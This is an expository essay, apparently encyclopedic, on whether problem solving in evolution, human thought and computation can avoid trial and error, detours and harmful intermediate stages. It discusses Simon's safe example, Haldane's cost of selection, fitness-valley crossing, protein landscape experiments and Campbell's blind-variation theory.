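# Can good solutions be reached without trial and error or harmful intermediate steps?

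## What is trial-and-error search, and what would it mean to do without it?

In trial-and-error search, a solver tries a possible solution, observes how well it works, and then alters or replaces it. Natural selection works roughly like this, with organisms as the things tried and survival as the test. So does much human work, as when engineers build prototypes that break, chemists run reactions that yield nothing, and writers cross out sentences. Both processes produce failures, some of them harmful. Some theorists describe a direct optimiser, a system that would instead compute the option that scores highest on an explicit goal for each problem and choose it without failing first. Whether any search can avoid false starts, detours and dangerous stages is a question for evolutionary biology, the psychology of problem solving and computer science, and it also matters to arguments about risky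 technologies.

### Candidates, tests and edits

A *candidate* is one possible solution, complete or partial, that a search produces or considers, such as a genome, a drawing of a bridge or the first few moves of a plan. The *search space* is the set of all candidates open to the search. The *objective* is the standard that makes one candidate better than another, and the *evaluator* is the test applied to candidates in practice, such as survival, an experiment, a formula or a person's opinion. The objective and the evaluator can rank candidates differently. A chess player's objective is to win, but in the middle of a game the player has to judge moves by a rough estimate of the position, which is often wrong.

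Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, built their account of problem solving from two of these parts. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976), they said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means using the generator to produce something that passes the test. They argued that a solver does not simply generate the right thing at once because knowing how to test a solution does not supply a way of constructing one. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, but no known procedure generated only winning moves, so players and programs had to use trial and error, generating alternatives and examining them.

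In trial-and-error search, the solver generates a candidate, tests it, edits it based on the result, and tests again. Newell and Simon described search similarly, as generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. "Generate-and-edit search" is a convenient description of this loop in both evolution and human work, but it is not an established name. *Self-Edit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase more narrowly, for a process in which a language model writes a program, the program runs on an example test, and a second model uses the result to correct the faults.

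Generators differ in how much information they use about which variants will succeed. Variation is *blind* when its generator uses none. Blind variation need not be random. A thief who tries a lock's combinations in numerical order is searching blindly, even though he follows a strict rule.

At the other extreme, the loop can run without a single error. Newell and Simon gave the example of solving a simple algebraic equation, such as 5X + 3 = 2X + 12. One could try numbers for X until one fits, but a pupil who knows algebra subtracts 2X from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 3, and gets X = 3. Each line is a candidate made by editing the line above it, and the pupil discards none. This works because the rules of algebra allow only edits that leave the solution unchanged, and the difference between the current line and the form "X = a number" shows which edit to make next. Newell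 and Simon remarked that there were a few trials here but no error, and they thought such cases exceptional. In most problems, on their account, a well-informed generator slows the growth in the number of possibilities to examine but does not stop it.

### The safe with ten dials

The number of errors a search makes depends heavily on what the evaluator reveals about partly correct candidates. Simon (1962) illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with an example he credited to D. P. Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. If the only signal is whether the door opens, a thief should expect to try about half of them, 5 × 10¹⁹, which would take about 1.6 trillion years at one combination a second.

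Now suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, which takes about 50 settings on average, then leaves it there and goes on to the second. Opening the safe takes about 10 × 50 = 500 settings, or eight minutes at the same pace.

The saving also depends on the dials being independent, so that the right setting for the third dial stays right wherever the thief later sets the seventh. If the correct setting of every dial depended on the positions of the others, turning one dial would make the earlier settings wrong, and the thief would have to go back and change them. Undoing an earlier choice to try another is called *backtracking*, and the thief can avoid it here because the dials are independent.

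Even with perfect clicks, about 490 of the thief's 500 settings are wrong. Partial feedback has cut the work by a factor of 10¹⁷, but only prior knowledge of the combination would remove the remaining errors. Simon recognised previous experience as a second source of guidance besides feedback, and wrote that it can greatly reduce trial and error, or eliminate it altogether, when a problem is similar to one already solved. A thief who made these errors while opening the same safe last week now needs only ten settings, all of them right.

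Simon used the safe as an analogy for both thought and evolution, but he said it was unclear whether it modeled biological evolution well. He also said it might overstate the reduction in trials, because it treats every arrangement of the parts as equally probable.

People break problems into parts in this way so often that some writers object to picturing search as the production and rejection of whole solutions. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a LessWrong post by johnswentworth (2022), calls that picture "babble and prune" and argues that people mostly do something else. Someone planning a trip to the grocery shop sees that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they find a gap in the calendar first and then pick whichever shop is near, rather than imagining a hundred complete trips and discarding ninety-nine. A reader, Leon Lang, replied that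 the babbling seemed to have moved to a lower level, since something still has to go through the calendar slots or the list of shops. johnswentworth answered that babbling scales very badly with the number of dimensions of a problem but works well enough on a small piece, so most of the useful work is cutting the problem into small pieces. Simon's safe illustrates both points, because the clicks turn one problem with ten dials into ten problems with one dial, and the thief still babbles within each of those.

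### What a failure costs

Trying 490 wrong settings matters little if the thief has eight minutes. But if the safe burned its contents at the first wrong turn, the thief would face a different kind of problem, even with the same dials, combinations and clicks.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued that the word "optimiser" covers two clusters of things. One is *selection*, in which a process compares many candidates and outputs one. His standard case is an algorithm such as simulated annealing, which constructs a candidate, gets feedback on its quality, and repeats this many times before returning a single answer. Such a process can try any element of the search space, the quality of one candidate does not depend on which others came before it, and only the final output counts. He uses natural selection as an example of how powerful repeated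 filtering can become.

In *control*, a system steers a single course of events and gets no second attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators to change its direction, and flies only one of the paths it could take. Each decision along the way affects both the result and the choices that remain.

In selection, a failed candidate therefore does little harm. Testing it uses some resources, but it doesn't make the other candidates worse and forms no part of the output. In control, there is only one sequence of moves, and a bad move stays in it. Often the controller can correct the error, as a missile that has drifted left can steer right, but it can't recover the time and fuel. Sometimes it can't correct the error, because the move has led into a *trap*, a bad state from which there is no return.

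Selection and control often occur together. A chess program uses selection when it considers many moves and discards nearly all of them, but it uses control in the game itself, where it plays one move at a time and can't take it back. Demski calls search inside a controller the best known way of building very powerful controllers. Whether a problem calls for selection or control also depends on the resources that testing requires. If evaluating an option takes almost no resources, a process can check every option and output the best. As the resources required grow without limit, the process can't run any tests, so it must put forward one candidate and try to make it a good one.

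Demski was unsure exactly where the line between selection and control falls. One test he considered is whether only the end result matters or each outcome along the way matters too. A company may let a neural network perform badly through millions of training steps in the laboratory, but would hesitate to train it on a live website, because the usual training method can make performance much worse for a while before making it better. By this test, the multi-armed bandit problem counts as control. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and can learn about them only by playing. As in selection, nothing the gambler does changes the machines, but every pull pays out or fails to, so the gambler can lose money while learning. Evolution fits the test poorly. Demski counted it as selection, but admitted that by this test it looks more like a process in which every outcome counts.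 He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system, and said that he was still somewhat confused. The distinction is informal, but it is enough here to separate the number of failures from the harm they do.

### False starts, digressions and harmful states

Doing without trial and error could mean avoiding any of three things. A *false start* is a candidate or line of work that the solver begins and then abandons. A *digression* is a step on the route to the goal that looks like a move away from it by the measure the search uses. A *harmful intermediate state* is a state on the way to the solution that does damage, whether or not the final solution is good.

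False starts, digressions and harmful steps can each occur without the other two. For example, a thief opening a safe whose dials click when set correctly makes hundreds of false starts. None of them is a digression, because the number of correctly set dials never falls, and none damages the safe.

Many mazes have a correct route that includes a digression, a stretch that leads away from the exit before turning back. A walker who knows the route and follows it abandons nothing and comes to no harm, but the straight-line distance to the exit increases during that stretch. The digression therefore goes against a reasonable rule of thumb, which johnswentworth uses as an illustration, of preferring directions that reduce that distance.

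A surgeon can perform a routine appendix removal without false starts or digressions, making every cut according to plan and getting closer to the appendix with each one. But the patient still has an open wound in the abdomen for most of an hour, and would be worse off than before the operation if the surgeon stopped at that point.

False starts, digressions and harm are separate problems, and a measure that reduces one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. A surgical team that rehearses on models may make more false starts than one that does not, but harm fewer patients. A walker in a maze who refuses ever to move further from the exit will avoid some dead ends but may never get out, because the route may lead away from the exit first. Without a map, the walker can't tell a digression from a false start until they see where it leads.

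Whether a method involves trial and error can also depend on where one looks for false starts. Newell and Simon discussed a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and asked whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements of tiles would take an enormous number of attempts, all of which would fail. It is quicker to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every tile covers one of each. No covering is therefore possible, and one can show this without placing any tiles. But Newell and Simon doubted that this approach avoids search. Instead of searching among arrangements, the solver may have searched among ways of describing the board, and made false starts there.

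### Where harm can arise

Harm can occur at three points in a search. The most familiar is when a candidate solution is tested in the world. A doctor who compares two treatments of unknown merit is like the gambler at the slot machines, except that the patients bear the losses. How serious a failure is depends on who bears it. In evolution, where the test is an organism's life, a failed variant may kill the organism that carries it, but a lineage with many members can lose most of them and continue.

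A second possible source of harm is the computation used to consider a candidate. Testing candidates in a model instead of in the world usually removes most of the harm. Demski mentions training a neural network to control a robot on data from a physics simulation, where a crash breaks nothing. Such tests ordinarily use up only time and electricity. But some candidates are dangerous to work out in detail. A chemist who designs a route to a nerve agent on paper, meaning only to rule it out, has still written a recipe that somebody else could follow. A model can also be wrong, so a candidate that passes every simulated test may still cause harm when it is first used.

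Third, harm can arise during the move from the present state to the chosen one, even when the choice is correct and the search for it was harmless. For example, a country where people drive on the left might decide, for good reasons, to drive on the right. Either arrangement is safe once everybody follows it, but if half the drivers switch on Monday and the other half on Tuesday, driving on Monday will be very dangerous. A better method of deciding which side to drive on would not reduce this danger, but the government could avoid it by closing the roads overnight for the change, if closing them is practical.

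## Does natural selection have to pass through worse forms to reach better ones?

New candidates in natural selection come from mutations, which are changes in an organism's genes. Mutation is a form of blind variation, and few mutations help. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (Nelson and Grishin, 2019) simulated the evolution of small proteins and then made random changes to the evolved ones. About 47% of the changes were strongly harmful and about 0.7% were beneficial.

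Even a beneficial mutation usually disappears. An organism's *fitness* is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave compared with other members of its population. In the model used in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009), a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 1% chance of spreading through the population. Otherwise it is lost because its first few carriers happen to die or fail to reproduce.

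Natural selection therefore can't work without failures, which are organisms that die early or leave no offspring. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all knowledge grows by the same process of blind variation and selection. Whether worse forms have to come before better ones is a separate question. Every living organism descends from ancestors that all reproduced, so the outright failures are never among them. But some of those ancestors may have been less fit than their parents, and a later improvement may have depended on that decline.

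### The cost of replacing one variant with another

J. B. S. Haldane's *The cost of natural selection* (1957; reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990) calculates how many deaths natural selection requires even when every change is an improvement. His main example was the peppered moth. Until about 1800, most of these moths in England were pale, and birds had trouble seeing them against the pale lichen on tree trunks. Then industrial smoke killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, making a rare dark variant harder to see than the pale moths. The dark variant spread because birds ate a great many pale moths.

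Haldane counted the *selective deaths* in such a replacement, which are the deaths that would not have happened if every member of the population had carried the favoured variant. Offspring that an organism fails to produce count in the same way.

The simplest case is a population of constant size in which each organism has one copy of each gene. Let *p* be the share of the population with the new variant and *q* = 1 − *p* the share with the old one. For every 100 carriers of the new variant that survive, 100 × (1 − *k*) carriers of the old one survive, so *k* measures the strength of selection. Selective deaths in one generation then make up a fraction *kq* of the population. If *k* is small, *q* falls by about *kq*(1 − *q*) per generation. Adding up the deaths over the whole replacement gives the total cost *D*, measured in population-sizes:

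D = ∫ kq dt = ∫ dq / (1 − q), taken from q = 0 to q = q₀, which equals −ln(1 − q₀) = −ln p₀

Here *q₀* and *p₀* are the starting shares, and the strength of selection, *k*, has cancelled out. If a variant starts at a frequency of 0.0001, the number of selective deaths needed for it to take over is −ln(0.0001), or about 9.2, times the population size, which is 9.2 million deaths in a population of a million. The replacement takes roughly 1,800 generations if the new variant has a 1% advantage and roughly 18,000 if it has a 0.1% advantage, but the total number of deaths is nearly the same. The starting frequency has more influence. Deaths total 4.6 times the population size for a variant that starts at 1%, and 13.8 times for one that starts at one in a million.

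The result fails when selection is extreme. If a new poison killed every carrier of the old variant at once, the deaths would total just under one population-size, because selection would finish in one generation. But only one organism in 10,000 would survive, and the population might well die out.

Animals and plants usually have two copies of each gene, and selection acts less efficiently on a variant that a second copy can mask, so replacing a variant takes more deaths. Haldane estimated that most such replacements require total deaths equal to 10 to 100 times the population size, and he took 30 times as typical. He also guessed that a species could rarely sustain selective deaths of more than about 10% of its members per generation. At that rate, it could replace one gene variant every 300 generations.

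He also didn't think that a species could reduce the number of deaths by changing several genes together. Suppose three variants are each present in one bacterium out of 10,000. About one bacterium in 10¹² will have all three by chance, and selection could then spread its descendants. −ln(10⁻¹²) is 27.6, exactly three times the 9.2 for a single variant, so the process might be quicker but the number of deaths is the same.

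Here the deaths fall on carriers of the old variant, and the average fitness of the population rises at every stage. Evolution can therefore be very wasteful without passing through worse forms on the way to better ones.

### Would those organisms have died anyway?

Comparisons of proteins between species seemed to show much faster change than Haldane's figure of 300 generations implied, and this conflict became known as Haldane's dilemma. *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection*, on the website Frozen Evolution, gives one reply in its title. Under *hard selection*, a poorly adapted organism dies whatever its neighbours are like, while under *soft selection*, organisms compete for a fixed number of places. If a wood has room for a hundred saplings and ten thousand seedlings come up, 9,900 will die whether or not they differ genetically, so selection affects which seedlings die but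 not how many. Haldane had seen part of this himself, noting that a moderate loss of reproductive capacity makes little difference to numbers where a species is already crowded.

Another reply is that one death can count towards many replacements. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled *truncation selection*, in which the least fit half of a population dies in each generation and fitness depends on all the genes together. An organism in the bottom half tends to carry several inferior variants, and its death removes them all. But Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) point out in *Substitution load revisited* that Maynard Smith also assumed the surviving half could always produce enough young to restore the population, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from truncation and how much from unlimited fertility.

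Matheson and colleagues think the most serious fault in Haldane's speed limit is that he compared the average organism with an ideal one that carries every favoured variant at once. When many variants are spreading, no such organism is likely to exist. Warren Ewens, a mathematical geneticist, instead compared the average with the best organism likely to be present. In a population of a million, with variants that each give a 1% advantage, this reduced the interval between substitutions from 300 generations to about 20.

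Two other geneticists, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein, derived a limit that does not depend on an ideal organism. Let *b* be the number of young per adult that remain after all deaths unrelated to genes. A population of constant size can lose only the surplus above one to selection, so the shortest average interval between replacements is −ln *p₀* / ln *b* generations. If *p₀* = 0.0001, the interval is 97 generations when *b* = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, and 13 generations when *b* = 2.

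The speed limit therefore depends on how large a share of deaths can be selective, which Matheson and colleagues were the first to measure directly. They used records of 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, which other researchers had grown at two sites, with more or less water and at high or low density. The selective share ranged from 8.5% to 95%, and it was highest among crowded plants with little water in Madrid. Matheson and colleagues warn that wild populations and species with fewer young may differ from these cultivated, experimental plants. But the results make it hard to treat 10% as a general ceiling.

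These replies weaken Haldane's speed limit more than his count of failures. In a population of constant size, a new variant can replace an old one only if carriers of the old one leave fewer descendants. Under soft selection, many of those carriers would have died anyway, so less of the harm can be attributed to selection, but the search still depends on their leaving fewer descendants.

### Fitness landscapes and valleys

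In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the *fitness landscape*, which biologists still use to think about whether natural selection must pass through worse forms. Each point on the landscape is a possible set of genes, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and the height of a point is the fitness of an organism with those genes. Selection tends to move a population uphill. A *peak* is a point from which any one mutation leads down, so a population on a low peak can't reach a higher one by improvements alone.

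In 1970, Maynard Smith compared protein evolution to a word game in which the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. WORD can become GENE by way of WORE, GORE and GONE. Every stage has to be a real word, and he argued that every stage in the evolution of a protein likewise has to be a working protein. His condition allows the protein to get a little worse as long as it still works. One can also study mathematically whether a route with only acceptable stages exists.

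A *fitness valley* is the set of less fit forms that lie between a population's present form and a fitter one. Valleys occur because the effect of a mutation can depend on which other mutations are present. For example, a change in a hormone's shape may be useless or harmful until the receptor that detects it changes to match, and the receptor's change may be equally useless alone. With both changes, the organism may gain a new signal.

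### How a population crosses a valley

Weissman and colleagues describe two ways an asexual population can reach a fitter form that requires two mutations when the first mutation alone is harmful.

In a small population, the harmful intermediate can take over by chance. Some families leave more descendants than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and the resulting random changes are called *genetic drift*. In a population of fewer than about a hundred, drift can easily outweigh a disadvantage of 1%. Once every member has the first mutation, the second is an improvement and can spread by selection, but until it does, the whole population is worse off than before.

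In a large population, the intermediate type almost never takes over. But a few carriers keep appearing, and one of their descendants may acquire the second mutation before the lineage dies out. In *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied this process in cancer, where a normal cell may need two successive mutations to become dangerous. They called it a stochastic tunnel because the population crosses the fitness valley without ever consisting entirely of the intermediate type.

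The rate of crossing is the number of new intermediates per generation multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to success. For a large population and a clearly harmful intermediate, the analysis by Weissman and colleagues gives approximately:

crossings per generation ≈ Nμ₀ × μ₁s/δ

*N* is the number of organisms. *μ₀* is the chance per generation that an organism of the original type acquires the first mutation, and *μ₁* is the chance that a carrier of the first acquires the second. *δ* is the fitness disadvantage of the intermediate, and *s* is the fitness advantage of the final form, both relative to the original.

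The term *μ₁s/δ* comes from following the family of a single intermediate. Most such families die out within a few generations. With probability about *δ*, the family lasts for about 1/*δ* generations and grows to about 1/*δ* members, which gives roughly 1/*δ*² opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity produces a successful double mutant with probability *μ₁s*, because the mutation has to occur and then avoid being lost by chance while it is still rare. Multiplying *δ* by 1/*δ*² and by *μ₁s* gives *μ₁s/δ*. If *δ* is smaller than √(*μ₁s*), the disadvantage is too slight to matter, and the chance of success is about √(*μ₁s*) instead.

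Suppose a population of 100,000 needs two mutations to reach a better form, each with a mutation rate of one in a million. The first mutation alone is a 1% disadvantage, but the two together are a 1% advantage. A new intermediate appears about every ten generations and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the better form, so the population needs about ten million generations to reach it. If the intermediate were harmless, the wait would be about 100,000 generations. A population of ten million could also get there in about 100,000 generations, even with the harmful intermediate, because it produces a hundred times as many intermediates.

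In this example, the population of 100,000 contains on average only about ten carriers of the harmful mutation at any moment, each with 1% lower fitness. The line that leads to the better form passes through a worse one, but nearly all of the population keeps the original form. Tunneling in a large population differs in this way from drift in a small one, where the whole population can get worse first.

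Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, showed that sexual reproduction can speed up a crossing by bringing together mutations from two parents, or slow it down by separating them again. A population may also cross a valley to a greater improvement even when a smaller one is immediately available. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* models these two outcomes and finds that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate improvement, while smaller and larger populations cross the valley more often.

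### Counting the uphill routes

A model can be used to estimate how long it takes to cross a valley, but only experiments can show how often there is a way round. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down antibiotics in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006). Five mutations in the enzyme together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The researchers built all 32 combinations of these mutations, put each into bacteria, and measured the lowest dose of cefotaxime that stopped growth.

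Five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. In 102 of them, at least one step failed to raise resistance, so the researchers counted those orders as closed to natural selection. In the other 18, resistance rose at every step, and the researchers calculated that evolution would follow one of the best two to four of these about half the time.

The mutations' physical effects explain why some orders are closed. One mutation, G238S, helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes the protein less stable. Another, M182T, makes the protein more stable. Bacteria with the original enzyme tolerated 0.088 micrograms of the drug per millilitre. G238S alone raised this to 1.4, and adding M182T raised it to 32. If M182T comes first, resistance does not rise, so selection does not make the mutation spread.

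Evolution could reach the best form in this landscape without passing through worse ones. The landscape has a single peak, and from each of the other 31 combinations at least one of the mutations raised resistance, so a population that accepted only improvements could never get stuck. Each of the 102 closed orders includes a step that did not help, so someone who added the five mutations in a random order would have an 85% chance of including such a step. The example may be a favourable one, because the team started from mutations already known to work well together, and known successes may over-represent improvements that are easy to reach.

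A much larger experiment by Andrei Papkou, Andreas Wagner and colleagues, from 2023, did not start from a chosen success. The team varied the gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that bacteria need for growth and that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. As *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning* describes, they altered nine positions in the DNA, which specify three neighbouring building blocks at the active site of the enzyme. Each position can hold any of four DNA letters, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, variants. The researchers made nearly all of them and measured how well bacteria with each variant grew in the presence of the drug. Only 17,774 variants, or 6.8%, were viable, according to the review *How far can you go?*

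Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks in this landscape, about one in every 510 variants, and called it highly rugged. But they also found that the highest peaks could be reached by many routes that improved at every step. One reason may be that each variant has 27 neighbours that differ by one DNA letter, and it is a peak only if none of them is better. A two-dimensional picture of a landscape shows far fewer directions, so it exaggerates how easily a population gets trapped.

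*Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment*, a later paper on faster ways of designing proteins, gives some idea of how far this result extends. It compares five measured protein landscapes. The three in which researchers had varied three sites, including one for dihydrofolate reductase, had relatively few local peaks and an accessible highest peak. The effects of the mutations also came closest to adding up in these three. Most proteins have hundreds of sites, so it is uncertain whether larger landscapes are as easy to climb.

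The drug and the version of the enzyme can also affect how easily evolution reaches resistant forms. In *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance*, Costanzo, Brown and Hartl (2011) put the malaria parasite's gene for this enzyme into yeast and studied resistance to the drug chlorcycloguanil. They found several peaks, and some highly resistant forms were harder for evolution to reach than others.

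### What happens without harmful mutations

Arthur Covert, Richard Lenski and colleagues tested the need for worse forms more directly in 2013 by preventing all harmful mutations. This is impossible with living organisms, so they used Avida, a program in which small pieces of computer code copy themselves and compete for space. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, which also uses Avida, describes each digital organism as a sequence of instructions drawn from 26 types. The organism copies its own code, sometimes with errors, and in a full population its offspring replaces a randomly chosen organism. Organisms that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.

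Covert and colleagues compared ordinary populations of digital organisms with populations in which the program disallowed every mutation that lowered fitness. Over the long run, the ordinary populations reached significantly higher fitness. Some harmful mutations had served as intermediate steps to complex functions that the other populations could not reach. The benefit of allowing harmful mutations shrank or vanished when the researchers made the mutation rate much higher or lower, but it persisted when the organisms could exchange code in a form of sex.

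This is the best evidence here that worse intermediates can be necessary for the best results, because the experiment tested what happened when they were removed. But it doesn't show that improvement in general depends on them, and the size of the effect in a computer world with 26 instructions may not be a good guide to its size in animals or bacteria.

### How past selection can make new variation less harmful

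The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart proposed that organisms have come to vary in ways that are more likely to be useful, which they called *facilitated variation*. Mutations still occur regardless of whether they would be useful, but their effect on an organism's body depends on how the organism develops, and past selection has shaped development.

A longer leg can evolve without passing through worse forms. As an embryo grows, its muscles and nerves adjust to the bone, and blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen, so one mutation that lengthens the bone can produce a working leg. If bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels each needed their own mutation, a longer bone alone would be harmful, and the lineage would have to pass through a series of worse forms to reach a working longer leg.

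Some of this adjustment is itself trial and error. A developing embryo makes more nerve cells than it needs, and many that fail to connect to a target die. These failures do far less harm because they kill cells inside one animal rather than whole animals.

Merav Parter, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used computer simulations in 2008 to study how facilitated variation could evolve. They selected logic circuits and models of folded RNA to meet changing goals that combined the same smaller tasks in different ways. These populations adapted quickly to new combinations, and even to some goals that included a new task. The evolved structures had become more modular, so a mutation was more likely to alter one function without disrupting the others. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* applies a similar idea to Avida, with environments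 that change in cycles.

Facilitated variation lets later evolution proceed with fewer failures, but it is itself a product of earlier failures. It works like the previous experience that helps Simon's problem solver, except that the experience is stored in how the organism develops rather than in a memory. It should help less when a new environment has little in common with the old ones, because the changes that development makes easy may then be the wrong ones.

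### Needed, or merely common?

Worse intermediates are common. Nelson and Grishin traced the ancestry of genes in simulated populations to see how often they had crossed a valley, using mutation rates based on human mitochondria. Over the equivalent of about six million years, 36% of the sampled genes had crossed a valley of at least moderate depth, and about 3% had crossed one three times as deep. At the population size they assumed for humans, these depths correspond to fitness losses of roughly 0.2% and 0.6%. But the populations were already well adapted and mostly stayed that way. In the deepest crossings, a harmful change was usually followed by another at the same site, which restored a building block similar to the original.

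How often improvements need such a step is much less certain. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* cites a computer study in which nearly a third of improved variants could be reached only through a less fit one. But in the two bacterial experiments, the best forms could be reached through improvements alone. Weissman and colleagues wrote in 2009 that very little was known about which landscapes are typical in nature, and experiments on a few sites in a few proteins aren't enough to establish this. The evidence suggests that populations can usually find some improvement without getting worse first, but may miss the best forms if they never get worse.

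The answer also depends on which changes count as one step. In the hormone and receptor example, there is a valley only because the two mutations normally happen separately. If one event changed both, the organism would go straight from the old signal to the new one. Such events are rare in nature because the chance of two particular mutations in the same birth is roughly the product of their separate chances, which are both very small.

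## Do people solve problems by trial and error too?

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), Donald Campbell argued that human problem solving is the same kind of process as evolution, even though people usually have some idea of what will work before they try it. He argued that this foresight is itself a product of trial and error, and that using it involves more trial and error.

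Gary Cziko, in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, a chapter of his book *Without Miracles* (1995), quotes Campbell's main claims. In simpler words, they are:

- Every genuine gain in knowledge rests on blind variation and on selective retention, which means keeping the variants that work.
- Shortcuts that replace part of this process, such as eyesight and reasoning, contain knowledge that came from earlier blind variation and selection.
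- These shortcuts also contain some blind variation and selection in their own operation.

Cziko explains shortcuts with the example of a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. With only his hands, he has to feel his way along the walls and may trip over furniture or fall down the stairs. With a long cane, he can tap the space ahead of him. He knows no more about where the door is and may make just as many wrong guesses, but they do him much less harm. Campbell thought that eyesight and thinking take this further. Someone who wants to fit a piano into a living room can imagine a dozen arrangements of the furniture, reject eleven, and move the sofa only once. Karl Popper and Daniel Dennett also described thought as a way to test ideas at less risk.

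Campbell argued, roughly, that every discovery involves blindness because someone who already knows the solution has no problem to solve, while someone who doesn't know it has to guess. But someone can know something about the solution without knowing all of it. When a car won't start, an experienced mechanic doesn't check the muffler. Campbell agreed that most human guesses are well informed. He replied that such knowledge comes from the past and only narrows the search, and that the search among the remaining possibilities is still blind. The blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes him making the same point about the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that Newell and Simon helped write.

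This reply works only if the solver's knowledge leaves more than one possibility open.

### When there is nothing left to guess

Suppose someone wants to know a tree's height. Its shadow is 12 metres long, and the shadow of a metre stick beside it is 1.5 metres long, so the tree is 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 metres tall. They have learned something new about the world without trying and rejecting any other height.

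Campbell could answer that his claim covers only "inductive achievements", and that deduction only draws out what a person's knowledge already implies. But this makes the claim much narrower, because much practical problem solving consists of drawing out such implications. He could also say that measuring the shadow involves blind search, because he regarded looking around as a substitute for walking around and bumping into things. He admitted that most people find it hard to think of vision this way. Even if we accept his view of vision, the division involves no guessing.

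Copying is another difficulty for the view that people solve problems by trial and error. *Universal Selection Theory*, a later chapter of Cziko's book, gives the example of pushing a blank brass key into a lock and using the marks the lock leaves to shape a key that fits. A computer can also do something new once its owner copies a program onto it. Cziko points out that copying a program only moves existing knowledge, and that the programmer first had to find and remove many errors. This seems right about the program, but the new key doesn't have to be copied from another key, since the information comes from the lock.

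Some methods produce wrong answers on the way to a right one without being blind. To find the square root of 10, for example, you can guess 3, divide 10 by 3 to get 3.3333, and average the two to get 3.1667. Doing the same with 3.1667 gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. The first two answers are wrong, but each one determines the next, so you don't have to guess again. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, defends Campbell's general approach but agrees that successive answers of this kind aren't blind variations. Cziko says much the same about the usual method of training neural networks, which uses the network's errors to calculate how to adjust it. He adds that the training can get stuck at a poor solution, and that somebody then has to restart it from new random settings.

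Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces a good fit works by selection. The claim that shortcuts always contain blind search is therefore false, though Cziko accepts that the shortcuts originally came from blind search.

### Does every shortcut depend on earlier errors?

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* applies this last claim to earlier and earlier attempts. People expect certain things to work because of earlier successes and failures. If something guided those attempts, it came from still earlier ones, and so on back to attempts that had no guidance. The page presents this as a postulate, which is reasonable because nobody could trace most knowledge back that far.

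If the postulate is true, no good solution has a history free of errors. But that doesn't mean anyone has to make errors today. People may have needed many failed attempts to discover the geometry that gives the height of the tree, but others have since used it to measure towers and mountains the discoverers never saw, without repeating those attempts.

Old knowledge can also mislead. Cziko notes that a restriction that once made a search easier may later rule out the answer, as the belief that everything revolves around the Earth did in astronomy. Someone then has to try possibilities that experience seemed to exclude.

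### Cats, apes and insight

In the 1890s, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes they could open by, for example, pulling a loop of string. The cats scratched and pushed at whatever they could reach until something worked, and over many trials they gradually got out faster.

Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist, saw something different in the chimpanzees he studied on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. He hung bananas out of reach, or put them outside the cage and left a stick inside. Almost all the apes learned to climb on a box to reach a banana, and one stacked four boxes. All of them eventually used a stick to pull in food, but only two discovered how to join two rods into a longer one. An ape would often stop, appear to think, and then carry out the whole solution without a pause. Köhler called this *insight*, and thought the ape had begun to see the objects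 in a new relation to each other.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. A cat in one of Thorndike's boxes could not see how the string moved the latch, while Köhler's apes had the food and the tools in front of them. Köhler found that the apes often solved the stick problem faster when they could see the stick and the banana at the same time. His chickens behaved more like Thorndike's cats. When they had to move away from food to get round a barrier, they succeeded only if their frantic running happened to take them somewhere they could see the way round.

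Köhler later admitted that "insight" doesn't explain how a solver finds the right way of seeing a problem. His example was a geometry puzzle in which a rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circle's edge. The task is to find the length of the diagonal between the other two corners. The answer is obvious once one draws the second diagonal, because it is a radius of the circle and a rectangle's diagonals are equal. But Köhler asked why anyone would draw the second diagonal before knowing that it would help.

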